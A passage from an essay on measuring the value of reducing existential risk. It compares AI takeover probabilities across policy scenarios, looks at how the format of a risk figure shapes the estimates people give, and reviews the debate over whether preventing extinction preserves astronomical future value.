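By Lifland's estimates, moving from Plan D to Plan C makes survival 60% more likely but doubles expected value, because the worlds that avoid takeover are also more likely to have a great future. That share rises from 40% under Plan D (10 of every 25) to 50% under Plan C (20 of every 40). In MacAskill and Assadi's terms, the existential impact is the 15-point rise in survival times 40%, or 6 points. The trajectory impact is the 10-point rise in the share of great futures times Plan C's 40% chance of survival, or 4 points. An evaluator who looked only at takeover risk would miss those 4 of the 10 points gained.

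If a great future is worth only a tenth of the best feasible one, the 10-point gain falls to 1 point, but the proportional gain is still 100%.

A funder can't guarantee Plan C but could fund a campaign that might make it more likely. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan C would lower takeover risk by 15 basis points, and moving it to Plan A instead would lower the risk by 47. At $100 million per basis point, a funder should be willing to pay up to $1.5 billion for the first shift and $4.7 billion for the second. People may find it easier to judge whether a campaign could change the probability of a government policy by one percentage point than to guess how many basis points of risk it would remove, but they still have to trust the risk estimates for each plan.

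Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. Hamamoto also reports how far the other authors disagree. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the risk of takeover at 90% under Plan D and about 70% under Plan C, while Ryan Greenblatt puts it at 45% and about 20%. (The figures for the two plans come from different parts of the project, so the comparison is rough.)

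| Score for moving from Plan D to Plan C | Kokotajlo | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute reduction | 20 points | 25 points |
| Relative reduction | 22% | 56% |
| Survival factor | 3 | 1.45 |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.95 bits | 1.71 bits |

These two forecasters nearly agree on the percentage-point reduction but not on the relative reduction, even though people with different views of the danger are supposed to find the relative reduction easier to agree on. The pattern makes sense if a slower race helps most when the outcome is in real doubt. Two forecasters can't establish a general rule, but they show that an evaluator shouldn't assume the relative reduction is the more widely shared estimate.

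Lifland's inputs also allow a rough check on logarithmic returns. He expects about 200 researcher-years of safety work under Plan D and a million under Plan A. That is a little over twelve doublings, with risk falling by an average of about 5% of the original risk per doubling. But Plan A also brings more computing power, openness and time, so the extra research can't account for the whole reduction.

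Even estimates by one person need careful labels. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of "total catastrophe" under Plan A, while the scenario gives a 19% to 30% chance of a misaligned takeover under the same plan. These figures may describe different events, since a takeover that left people alive might not count as a total catastrophe, so subtracting one from the other would not measure any effect.

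### How the format changes the answer

Moving from Plan D to Plan C removes 15 percentage points of takeover risk, cuts the risk by a fifth, makes survival 60% more likely and doubles the odds of survival. All four descriptions are correct, but readers probably won't find them equally impressive.

The best evidence on how people respond to the same risk presented in different formats comes from medicine. *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, by Akl, Oxman and colleagues, reviewed research up to October 2007 on health professionals, policymakers and consumers. It included 35 studies with 83 comparisons between formats. On average, people thought a treatment reduced risk by more, and were more willing to adopt it, when they saw the relative reduction rather than the absolute reduction or the number needed to treat. Health professionals responded in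 much the same way as consumers.

A more persuasive format isn't necessarily more informative. Akl and colleagues are unsure whether relative reductions help people make choices that fit their own values, and warn that people could misinterpret them. None of the comparisons measured what people did afterwards, and the studies varied in their results and methods. The review also doesn't cover catastrophic risks, where the gap between formats can be much wider, as it was for the asteroid telescope.

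The format of a probability affects the people who estimate it as well as those who read it. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, and their median estimate was 5%. In a follow-up survey, FRI gave participants examples of low-probability events and asked for the chance as odds, in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

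FRI changed two things at once, so the odds format, the examples or both could have caused the fall. People who rarely think about small probabilities may treat 1% as the lowest sensible answer. They may also copy the scale of whatever examples they see. In either case, the public's answers are weak evidence of how likely extinction is.

An absolute score depends heavily on the baseline risk. A programme that removes 5% of extinction risk would avert 20 million expected deaths if the risk were 5%, but only about 27 if it were 1 in 15 million. The relative reduction would be 5% in both cases.

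The median in the tournament was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. Replying to comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an FRI employee said the size of the effect in the public survey had surprised the team. The employee thought the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. This personal opinion is plausible but untested. Until someone runs the same experiment on experts, an evaluator who asks them to estimate small risks would do well to use both formats and check whether the answers match.

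### Whether a safer century means a better future

Even a good estimate of risk reduction still has to be converted into future value. The usual method assumes that worlds saved from extinction are about as valuable, on average, as other worlds that survive. Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, thinks this assumption is badly wrong.

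Vasco Grilo starts with the median of several funding bars, about $460 million per basis point, and an expected future of 1.4 × 10^52 lives. The usual calculation then gives about 3 × 10^39 lives saved per dollar. Grilo objects that the only obvious effect of preventing extinction in the next few decades is to make worlds with almost no future value less likely. Most of that probability might move to worlds that are only slightly better, such as one where humanity dies out a little later. Almost none of it need go to the rare worlds with astronomical value, which account for nearly all of the expected value.

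The objection is easier to assess with a formula. If w is the average value of the rescued worlds divided by the average value of worlds that would have survived anyway, then

proportional gain in expected value = w × (survival factor − 1)

The AI safety programme with a survival factor of 1.0125 raises expected value by 1.25% if w is 1, and by 0.0125% if w is 0.01. Grilo believes w is practically zero, but the future could be so large that even a tiny w would justify the spending. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, AI safety would still match bednets if w were 1 in 40 trillion.

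Grilo illustrates how w could be even smaller. If v is the value of a future, measured in lives, and the change in a future's probability is proportional to e^(−v), an intervention has essentially no effect on the chance of a future with 10^52 lives. However, this curve falls so fast that the intervention would also have essentially no effect on the chance of a future with 8 billion lives, which would rule out saving even the people alive today. Grilo says the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact curve, but it does depend on the effect shrinking extraordinarily quickly, and choosing an exponential assumes this without justifying it.

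Owen Cotton-Barratt replied with the case of a new danger that has a 1% chance of immediately ending the universe and otherwise does nothing. Adding the danger lowers the expected value of the future by 1%, so removing it must restore that 1%. Grilo accepted the arithmetic but answered that eliminating such a brief and enormous danger would be practically impossible. That answer addresses the difficulty of removing the danger rather than the value of doing so.

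Cotton-Barratt also compared humanity's present situation with birth. Birth is about 0.0001% of a person's life, yet medical care during it can add decades. Grilo replied that the next year of human life is a far smaller fraction of the possible future, about one part in 10^43, and that preventing a loss becomes harder as more value is at stake. Cotton-Barratt thought this second claim might be a reasonable starting assumption, but pointed out that it describes a pattern across many cases. Making the future more valuable would not by itself make an asteroid harder to deflect.

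The two also disagree about what counts as evidence. Grilo knows of no intervention whose measured effects on wellbeing last more than a few centuries, and takes this as a strong reason to doubt permanent effects. Cotton-Barratt thinks researchers are bad at measuring very long effects, and that it is better to study how such effects could arise than to assume that everything resembles the cases people can measure. He does think there is a substantial chance that preventing near-term extinction would not save astronomical value, mostly because humanity may never have had a chance of a future that valuable.

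Dan Keys imagined many civilisations like ours. If some eventually achieve astronomical value, a few of those probably came close to extinction first. Others would have achieved as much but had worse luck and went extinct. Saving a random civilisation from extinction would then have enormous expected value, unless civilisations with such futures are extremely rare, as Grilo thinks they are.

Fin Moorhouse compared the usual case for preventing extinction to that of a healthy 22-year-old stranded on a desert island, who can escape only by spending a dangerous week on a raft. A castaway who survives the week can expect to live for decades, so w is close to 1. If the castaway could instead wait two months for a guaranteed rescue, but with permanent damage to their health, w would be lower. Preventing extinction could also have a lower w if the means of doing it ruled out the best futures, as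 a strong world government might.

Grilo also estimates the chance of human extinction over the next ten years at about 1 in 10 million, or a thousandth of a basis point. If that estimate is right, nobody could reduce extinction risk this decade by a whole basis point.
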